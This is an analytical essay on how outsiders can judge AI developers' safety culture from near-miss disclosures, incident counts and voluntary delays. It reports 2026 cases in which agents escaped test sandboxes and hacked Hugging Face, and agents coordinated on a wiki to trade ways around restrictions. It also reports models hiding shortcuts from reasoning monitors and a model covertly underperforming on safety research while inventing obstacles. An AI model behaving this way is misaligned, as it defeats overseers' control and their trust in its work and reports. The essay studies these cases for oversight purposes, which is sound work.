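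People inside BP had better information than the injury rate. According to CSB, a 2002 study warned of an impending major incident at the site, the response to reports of serious problems over the next three years was ineffective, and a key risk for 2005 was worded "Texas City kills someone". Outsiders had less information, and OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, relied on much the same indicator as BP. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* reports that the investigators found OSHA's focus on inspecting sites with high injury rates had diverted its attention from other hazards.

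The nuclear study offers similar evidence. Of its 11 measures, only the industrial accident rate had no significant correlation with the overall culture score in either year.

AI developers have equivalents of the injury rate. A company can count how often its chatbot gives an offensive answer and reduce that number every quarter. The number is worth improving, but it does not measure whether an intruder could steal the model's weights, or whether anyone would notice an AI agent evading the company's internal monitoring. Indicators for severe hazards should describe the controls on those hazards. Examples are how many known monitoring gaps remain open and for how long, how often a model has launched with a safeguard unfinished, and how many of the last outside review's recommendations the company has carried out. Developers rarely publish such figures. When they are missing, an assessor should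 report less confidence and not substitute whatever number is available.

A clean record is weak evidence for a similar reason. The Baker Panel warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean all is well and can breed complacency. Suppose a company with a good culture has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a company with a poor culture has a 2 percent chance. The likelihood ratio for a year without a catastrophe is 99 to 98, or about 1.01, so it would take decades of such years to shift an assessor's odds noticeably.

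The panel is a good case for testing the four questions. BP set up an independent review and let it publish severe findings, even though doing so was damaging. But BP acted after 15 deaths and an urgent recommendation from the CSB, so the review is little evidence that its culture had been proactive. The panel thought that other companies had similar weaknesses. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB during the investigation, thought so too. According to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), she feared that the reliance on injury figures was widespread in the US process industry.

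### How an indicator decays once companies know it counts

A well-chosen indicator can also lose its value, as the staff surveys suggested by the EU's Code of Practice do. Likelihood ratios can measure the loss. In an invented example, 60 percent of proactive developers and 20 percent of the others publish accounts of their near misses, which gives a ratio of 3. A rating organization then announces that it will award points for publishing these accounts. Two years later, 90 percent of proactive developers and 75 percent of the others publish them, and the ratio has dropped to 1.2.

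If a rating rewards the existence of a near-miss report, a company can satisfy it by publishing one about a trivial event. Kroll and colleagues describe organizations that create the symbols of compliance without reducing risk, for example by producing the bare minimum of documents that a rule demands. They also note that a large amount of irrelevant documentation can be worse than none. Goncalves Filho and Waterson raise a related concern that organizations may manipulate safety culture scores when these are turned into league tables.

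Voluntary acts that require a large sacrifice should lose their value as evidence more slowly, since imitators must make the sacrifice too. How long they remain useful depends on how much a company gains from a good rating. If ratings begin to influence government contracts, insurance premiums or where top researchers choose to work, a company with a poor culture may gain more from such an act than it gives up.

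As with legal duties, an assessor can limit the damage by checking when a company adopted each practice and by asking for details beyond the scored list. A rating organization could also keep some of its criteria private or change them each year, though companies could then reasonably complain that they can't tell how it judges them. Brundage and colleagues face the same tension in their proposal for auditing AI developers. They want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but also want auditors to protect the criteria against gaming.

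### Culture is not a component

Scoring culture faces a more basic objection than gaming. Kroll and colleagues, borrowing a comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn against treating a safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. In their view, the elements of a safety culture have no predictable effect on risk. Culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. For example, a culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

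A developer might appoint an official critic to argue against each launch, but the effect of doing so can vary widely. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a designated devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or the other participants saw it as a formality. A critic without independence, information, protection or influence may only create the appearance of scrutiny. Engineers repeatedly warned about the cold before the Challenger launch, but the launch went ahead.

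Kroll and colleagues give a more encouraging example from ordinary software engineering. Some large technology companies set an "error budget", an agreed amount of unreliability, and delay new features once a service has used it up. Managers can often override the rule, but overriding it is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues say this works largely because leaders have committed to the rule in advance, and that it depends on their staying committed.

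The objection rules out using likelihood ratios, which attach a number to each act, as a fixed table of points for delays, disclosures and critics. Such a table would repeat the mistake that Kroll and colleagues describe. A ratio of 3 for an unforced delay means that the delay is three times as likely at a proactive company as at one that is not, rather than that delaying made the company three times as safe. The ratio also depends on how the company makes decisions. A delay may deserve a high ratio if a safety team can stop a launch, but a ratio near 1 if the chief executive decides alone.

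An assessor can still make a narrower claim. For Fenwick, the claim might be that the public record for 2026 fits a proactive company somewhat better than a calculative one, at least in the group that tests models, provided that the delay and the disclosure had separate causes. The assessor can list the acts, give the assumed ratio for each, and name the finding that would reverse the judgement, such as a memo showing that a chip shortage delayed the launch. The assessor cannot use this record to derive the probability that Fenwick will cause a catastrophe, or to rank Fenwick against a rival whose failures may be better hidden.

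## Judging disclosures of near misses

A published account of a near miss lets outsiders see how a developer's staff responded to a hazard that no rule covered. The decision to publish can also be evidence of safety culture. An assessor should judge the conduct and the candor of the account separately, because a company may describe poor conduct honestly or decent conduct misleadingly.

### What counts as a near miss

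A near miss may cause some harm, but much less than it could have. Aviation has fairly clear boundaries for near misses because rules set how far apart aircraft must stay. Two aircraft that pass much closer than that have had a near miss, whatever their pilots intended. AI developers have no agreed boundary of this kind, and they spend a good deal of time trying to make models misbehave. In red-teaming, staff tempt or attack a model to find out what it will do, and they learn something useful if it misbehaves.

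People disagree about how to describe incidents that begin in a test. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One critic told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argued that talk of an AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research company Apollo Research, was more worried that agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, kept choosing routes their operators had not authorized.

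The dispute matters less than it may seem for judging a company, because if the people who set up the test were at fault, the event is even more informative about their employer's culture.

A workable rule is to count an incident as a near miss if a safeguard the company was relying on failed. Suppose staff test whether a model will try to leave its sandbox (a closed test environment). An attempt that the outer barrier stops is a measurement, but it becomes a near miss if the model gets through a barrier that staff believed was solid, even if it only looks up a fact once outside. The false summaries the engineer found in the earlier example would count as a near miss if the company had been using such summaries to decide whether models were safe to release.

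People can disagree about what counts as a near miss under this rule, and a company has an interest in the answer. From May 24, 2026, OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where they traded answers to timed tasks and ways around their restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI classified this as research, as another example of behavior it had already documented, and did not announce it. It was a near miss under the rule above, because the agents were writing to other people's websites and the company's controls had not stopped them.

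### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly cleared the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a reporting program but soon asked NASA to run it, since pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 and has received more than two million reports. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts read it, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and then remove identifying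 information. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the people who can fix it. They also put anonymous accounts in a public database.

People who file reports get some protection from penalties in return. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it still records the violation, but it does not impose a fine or suspension as long as the breach was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Within those limits, a pilot who makes an honest mistake is better off reporting it than keeping quiet.

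AI developers have almost none of the safeguards that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives people who report near misses. No neutral body collects AI developers' near misses, and the confidential reports that state laws require go to government offices and cover few near misses. A company that admits a mistake gets no protection from penalties. So few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one an anonymous account described. Senior managers at an AI developer usually decide whether the public hears about an event, whereas an ASRS reporter needs nobody's permission.

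An AI developer therefore has more to lose from disclosure than a pilot does, and outsiders should expect to hear about only a small part of what goes wrong.

### What to check in a disclosure

An assessor can put five questions to any published account.

- **Who found the event first?** If a victim, a journalist or a volunteer did, the company may have had little choice about publishing.
- **How many days passed before the disclosure?** It is worth counting twice, from the day any employee first saw a sign of trouble and from the day the company understood what had happened.
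- **Does the account name causes inside the organization?** Most companies will readily blame a flaw in someone else's software. It is harder to admit that staff dismissed a warning or restarted a test too soon.
- **Did outsiders investigate, and who decided what they could examine?**
- **Did the follow-up that the company promised appear?**

It also helps to save each version of the account. Dubach defends the corrections that OpenAI and Hugging Face made as they learned more in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, because a dated correction preserves what each organization knew at the time and what changed. A company that changes its claims without saying so destroys that record.

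### The Hugging Face incident as a record of who knew what

OpenAI ran the hacking test to measure what its models could do, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared information on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

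The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Nothing |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. | Nothing |
| July 5 | After an internal service fails, responders open a security incident. The significance of the message board is not apparent to the leaders in charge. | Nothing |
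| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI does not notice. | Nothing |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent system of unknown origin. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads staff to connect their own models with the intrusion. They tell Hugging Face. | |
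| July 21 | | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| August 26 | | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. |

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous system had carried out from start to finish, although the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was accurate about the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had published its disclosure three days earlier.

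OpenAI disclosed its part quickly, one day after making the connection. But it could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. A company with a poor culture would probably have disclosed its part too, so the July 21 announcement is only weak evidence of a good culture, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1.

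The announcement came 16 days after the security incident of July 5, but about eight weeks after the first sign of trouble, the team's observations in late May. The longer gap is evidence about the company's culture, since it shows that bad news did not get from the people who saw it to the people who could act on it.

The June 27 decision looks much like the calculative reviewer closing the engineer's ticket. Staff investigated the alert, matched it to a known activity and let the activity continue. The July 5 response was more thorough. Responders took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, but they treated the event as a fault in one piece of software. The tests restarted two days later, and the agents were back on the internet the day after that.

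Outsiders know about the May sighting and the June decision largely because OpenAI disclosed them. Hugging Face could not have seen either. An assessor who marks the company down for its conduct in June should also give it credit for the August report, which contained damaging facts that OpenAI could probably have kept secret for a long time. The report was not unprompted, though, because by then the whole industry was asking what had gone wrong.

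The August documents list several causes inside the company. OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests, and the monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on this test. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, and earlier training had rewarded some of the same kinds of cheating. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

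OpenAI published two documents on the same day that describe the early warnings differently. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have", and lists weak escalation among the causes. Neither document explains why the May team's observations failed to reach the leaders of the July response. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing the processes involved. The result of that review would be more useful for judging safety culture than any of the technical detail.

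One of the fixes bears on whether OpenAI's safety culture is calculative or proactive. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A proactive company would have had such a rule before the accident, but OpenAI drew the right lesson from it.

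### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Under the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period the three could examine, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs of late May. OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR could state whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

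Other terms were more favorable to independence. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI twice invited the researchers back, once to give them a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps.

The investigators learned a lot about the agents, including that about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Because of the investigation's scope, they could report very little about the people who ran the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier called for investigators to have much wider access, including interviewing staff, running the models involved, and searching the training data for the source of the behavior. Official air accident investigators in the United States decide for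 themselves what to examine and can compel evidence.

METR also disclosed that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation faces the same pressure to soften a report, though few would disclose it.

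Critics had asked for more from the start. Three days after the first announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more detail and greater visibility into how companies use their own models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a list of 13 points to explore, and within a week he was working in OpenAI's offices as one of the three investigators.

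At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's 37-page report in August answered many of the open questions. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) still found it less technical than Hugging Face's account, noting that it lacked the prompt researchers had given the agents, any code, and examples of the agents' real messages. The last complaint is only partly fair, because OpenAI's accompanying post quotes several of those messages.

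OpenAI kept its main promises, which were to publish a technical report and to let METR and Redwood publish their findings. The report and the findings both came out 36 days after the first announcement.

### Disclosures that no victim forced

The Hugging Face case is a poor test of whether OpenAI would have disclosed the incident voluntarily, because the victim went public first. Four other disclosures from 2026 involved no publicly known victim, though some were made under other kinds of pressure.

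In October, Google described a mistake in one of its training runs. Staff had meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The model had become harder to monitor, although a glance at its reasoning would have suggested that it had improved.

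Disclosing this error counts in Google's favor, because nobody outside the company could have detected it. But Google may also have had a commercial motive. The account supports its existing policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning, and it appeared in a document about how responsibly the company had developed a new model. A calculative company might well publish an error that shows its policy to be right. The account deserves some credit, mainly for giving figures that other developers can use.

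OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), published on November 4, is harder to explain by commercial motives. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they used it for safety research. They tested the model on matched coding tasks and found that it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the task was described as safety research, compared with about 16 percent when it was described as capabilities work. An earlier model showed essentially no gap.

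The report disclosed to customers that a leading OpenAI model sometimes did worse work without saying so. It also acknowledged that the company's monitors had mostly missed the behavior and that its researchers had not found the exact cause. These admissions are awkward for a company that relies on its monitors, and they answer the question about internal causes more candidly than a tidy explanation would have. Of the four disclosures, this one seems the most likely to distinguish a proactive company from others.

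Its timing makes it harder to decide how much credit to give. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* had introduced a voluntary policy for investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers intend. OpenAI released it with six reports on behavior seen over the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also described a new internal process for reporting safety issues. When OpenAI publishes later reports that fall under the policy, it is doing what it promised, so an assessor should credit the promise once and then check whether the company keeps it.

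The promise followed outside pressure. Independent researchers published the wiki episode on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and said a reporting policy would follow within weeks. The policy took 11 days. According to SiliconANGLE, visitors from OpenAI's own network began browsing the wiki on June 21, and the agents' edits stopped the following day. If those visitors were staff looking into the problem, the company knew about it for about 75 days before outsiders made it public.

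Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) then described volunteers finding further sites that agents had used, and Fortune (2026) reported traces on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. A policy adopted while outsiders are finding and publicising cases is weak evidence of a proactive culture. It will become better evidence if reports under the policy continue after the volunteers and journalists have stopped looking.

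Anthropic's disclosure in July also had a trigger, but a milder one. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 past test runs for similar behavior by its own models. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and compromised real targets.

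Anthropic's search of its old records for an unwelcome answer was proactive, even if another company's accident suggested the idea. TWA could not take this step in 1974 because nobody had told it about United's near miss. Publishing the answer carried less reputational risk than it would have a month earlier, since OpenAI had already taken most of the criticism. The incidents had also gone unnoticed until the search, so the disclosure counts in favor of Anthropic's response but against its monitoring.

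Developers disclose near misses so rarely that they can still earn praise just for doing so. When OpenAI described problems with an unreleased internal model in July, the blog thezvi called the disclosure good news, but also called it bad news that such a disclosure counts as good news.

### Why counts of incidents mislead

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's unnamed sources expected the total to grow.

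The number combines real-world incidents with incidents in internal tests, including tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It also includes both successful and failed attempts by models to get around their restrictions. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, and many would not be near misses under the rule suggested earlier.

Mills also cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to the card, the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had built those tests so that the model could not complete the task without escaping. Companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more on their models. At that rate, about 670,000 such runs would produce 10,000 incidents, even if none occurred in ordinary use.

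Anthropic searched its old records and found that Claude models had left their test environments and reached the internet in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 percent. The rate in the system card is some 350 times higher, but it counts attempts to leave, in tests that gave the model no other way to succeed. Quoting either rate without describing how it was measured would be misleading.

Automated monitoring also causes confusion, because a count of flags partly measures how sensitive the monitor is. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review, and does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. Monitors also miss real problems.

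A simple formula shows what goes into a published total:

published incidents = runs × rate of misbehavior × share detected × share published

Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs in a year, its models misbehave in 1 percent of them, its monitors catch half of those cases, and it publishes a fifth of the caught cases. It will publish 100 incidents. If the total is 200 the following year, any one of the four factors may have doubled, and an outsider would need different evidence to recognize each.

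| What doubled | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of misbehavior | The models got worse. | The new model does worse than the old one on the same test with the same monitor. |
| Number of runs | The company tested more. | The company publishes the number of runs, and incidents per run stay level. |
| Share detected | Monitoring improved. | The new monitor, applied to last year's records, finds many more incidents there too. |
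| Share published | The company became more candid. | Outsiders find fewer incidents that the company knew about and had not published. |

Without a company's help, outsiders can sometimes estimate what share of its incidents it has published. Suppose a company publishes 40 incidents in a year and independent researchers find 20, five of which the company had already published. If the 20 are typical, the company published about a quarter of its incidents, and the true total is around 160. The comparison is useful even though the 20 may well not be typical, because outsiders mostly find incidents that leave traces on public websites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report that six independent investigators had found OpenAI's agents using ten further websites after the German wiki came to light. OpenAI had published nothing about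 the wiki, at least, before the outsiders did.

A falling count can be just as misleading. In Google's faulty training run, counting only the shortcuts that the model openly discussed would have shown an improvement.

NASA warns users of its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) database that voluntary reports are not a random sample and cannot show how common a hazard is. Analysts use them to find out what can go wrong. Assessors should read an AI developer's near-miss reports the same way, and should be suspicious of any ranking of companies by the number of incidents they have published.

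### The legal risk of candor

Unlike a pilot's report to NASA, which protects the pilot, a developer's public report can lead to an investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident the same week the company published its full report. Other state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

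In mid-October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

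Nothing public shows that the companies' disclosures caused the FTC's inquiry, and Hugging Face's announcement alone might have been enough to start one. Regulators also have good reason to ask about safety incidents at companies whose models break into other people's systems. But a detailed account of what staff knew, and when, is useful to anyone who wants to sue or fine a company, so its lawyers may advise saying less, especially about missed warnings. Legal caution can also affect investigations. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired the security company CrowdStrike to help with the response, a common arrangement that can make it easier to keep an expert's findings out of court.

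When candor is legally risky, even a proactive company may keep quiet, so silence is weaker evidence against it. A voluntary disclosure is stronger evidence in the company's favor because it accepted that risk. OpenAI's report on covert underperformance appeared about three weeks after the FTC confirmed its subpoenas, which makes the report somewhat stronger evidence.

The subpoenas could also encourage disclosure, because a company that must hand over its records on safety incidents may expect them to become public and prefer to publish its own version first. One sign of this would be a sudden release of reports on old incidents shortly before a hearing or a deadline. This explanation is less likely when the company publishes an incident within days of staff finding it.

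Lawmakers could reduce the risk by protecting AI developers that promptly report honest mistakes, roughly as ASRS protects pilots. The public would probably learn about more near misses, but each report would be weaker evidence of a proactive culture because the company would risk less by publishing it.

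## Judging delays and restricted releases that no threshold required

A developer that holds back a finished model gives up revenue and lets competitors catch up. A company that cared only about compliance would rarely choose to do this, so a delay that no law or threshold required is attractive evidence of a proactive culture. Outsiders can see few other acts that come as close to being a costly signal.

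But delays are hard to interpret, because a company that cites safety may also have other reasons to wait. It may lack the computing power to serve a new model to millions of customers, or the product may be unfinished. It may also want publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is.

Commercial delays presented as caution can make an apparent safety delay much weaker evidence of a proactive safety culture, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a given year 15 percent of proactive developers and 3 percent of other developers delay a model for safety reasons. If outsiders could recognize these delays, the likelihood ratio would be 5. Now suppose 20 percent of each group also have a commercial reason to delay and present it as caution. Outsiders would see an apparent safety delay at 32 percent of proactive developers and about 22 percent of the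 others, so the ratio would fall to 1.4. If they could identify and exclude nine in ten of the commercial delays, the ratio would rise to about 3.4.

### Checking the reason for a delay

Four checks help with the weeding.

- **Did the company state its reason at the time?** It can choose a later explanation to suit what has happened since.
- **Did it state a condition for going ahead?** Outsiders can check a condition such as "when an outside team has failed to break in". They can't check "when we are confident".
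- **Did it publish evidence that it met the condition?**
- **What did the delay cost?** This depends on whether the product was ready, what competitors released in the meantime, and whether the company found another way to sell the model.

Judging a delay or restriction also requires knowing who made the decision. In 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. Any company would be expected to obey such an order, so the suspension is not evidence of Anthropic's culture, even though to a customer it looks much like a developer withdrawing a model out of caution. Anthropic's conduct before the order could be evidence, for example if it had already found the problem that led to the order and told the government.

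Two older cases show how the checks work. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model that November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave its reason at the time and later published some evidence. But the model had little commercial value, so OpenAI gave up little by waiting, and critics suspected a publicity stunt.

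Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took the lead in a huge new market, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. An assessor should judge the cost of the delay as it looked when Anthropic made the decision. The delay was very expensive in hindsight, but few people in mid-2022 knew how large the market would be.

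### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but said it would not make the model generally available. Selected organizations that maintain important software could use it, but only for cybersecurity. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was the model's skill at hacking. In tests, it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use the model to break into systems, even though it could also help defenders find and repair flaws.

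Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a footnote to the card, the company states that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The footnote covers only that policy. Anthropic also tested the model under its Frontier Compliance Framework, and the EU's Code of Practice has its own rule about launches. An assessor should check both before calling the decision voluntary. Anthropic cites neither when it explains the decision, so the decision was probably voluntary.

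On a favorable reading, people at Anthropic used judgement that went beyond their rules. They noticed a hazard that their policy did not require them to address before release, and they gave up general sales of their best model because of it. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic had also, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior to check that it would not damage internal systems.

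On an unfavorable reading, the policy failed to identify a dangerous model. The card lists Anthropic's conclusions on four risks under the policy: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, misaligned models, and the automation of AI research. Hacking is not among them. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low. The model therefore met the policy's requirements even though Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release, and managers keener on revenue could have released it without breaking the policy.

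Anthropic relied heavily on judgement even where the policy did apply. The threshold for automating research is speeding up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

The two readings are compatible, because one is about the people and the other is about the policy. The favorable reading matters more for judging culture, since culture shapes the decisions that no rule covers. But a proactive company also rewrites its procedures after it finds a gap in them. By August Anthropic was working on new benchmarks for the latest hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Benchmarks are a start, but they don't commit the company to anything unless it attaches a threshold to them.

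The decision does reasonably well on the four checks. Anthropic gave its reason on the day of the announcement. It did not say what would have to change before the public could use Mythos Preview, only that the findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards. The cost was real but hard to estimate, because some 50 organizations, including large technology companies, got access, the publicity was enormous, and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic had enough computing power to offer the model widely. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable. Evidence that the company had the capacity to sell the model to everyone would raise it.

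### The complaint about a late publication

Critics soon accused Anthropic of breaking a smaller promise in the same policy. When the company publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on April 7, but some partners had been using the model for weeks by then. The discussion was late if giving them access counted as a public deployment.

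Outside readers, though not Anthropic itself, defended the company by arguing that "public deployment" ordinarily means access for the general public, in which case Anthropic did not yet owe anyone a discussion. That argument is hard to reconcile with the system card, where Anthropic quotes this duty in explaining how it made decisions about Mythos Preview. If the limited release of April 7 triggered the duty, it's hard to see why the earlier, even more limited release did not.

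A second, weaker complaint is that Anthropic published too late. The policy also set a 30-day deadline for publishing a discussion of any internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Anthropic published 42 days after staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24. It rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers disagree about whether a risk can be both very low and significant. The policy also didn't specify when the company had to decide whether a model qualified.

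A few weeks' delay to a document probably made little difference to anyone's safety. It is still relevant to culture because a proactive organization keeps its deadlines. The critics are right that a company shouldn't automatically get the benefit of ambiguity in a promise it drafted. But careful organizations sometimes misread their own policies, so one disputed deadline should only slightly lower our estimate of the chance that a developer's safety culture goes beyond compliance.

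### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI slowed down twice in the second half of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider pause that covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

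The second pause followed a model's escape from a restricted training environment, described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The date work resumed comes from Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news service.

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical threshold | On September 20, a research model used a gap in network filtering to contact an outside chatbot |
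| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned training run, and work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Training, evaluating and running the most capable models with tools |
| Length | Two weeks for reinforcement learning; the largest run and much of the Astra work were still on hold on August 18 | About six days from the announcement to October 1 |
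| Terms for resuming | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring, plus more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing; OpenAI would abandon the affected model's run and start a new one |

The August pause is mixed evidence because OpenAI had promised part of it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow work on Astra until suitable safeguards were in place. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, likewise wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. The restrictions on Astra therefore count as keeping a promise. OpenAI still deserves some credit for acting on preliminary results, which it announced the day after reaching its conclusion. A reluctant company could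 have kept testing for weeks in the hope of a lower score.

OpenAI went further than the rule about Critical models when it extended its new monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. But these measures followed a serious accident, so they look more reactive than proactive. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to accept in full, because the company's post lists the incident first of the two developments that led to them.

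The pause was probably expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI was also behind its main competitor, Anthropic, in revenue. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue from April to June was $6.7 billion and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion. But Altman said that a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect only later releases, so customers may hardly have noticed it.

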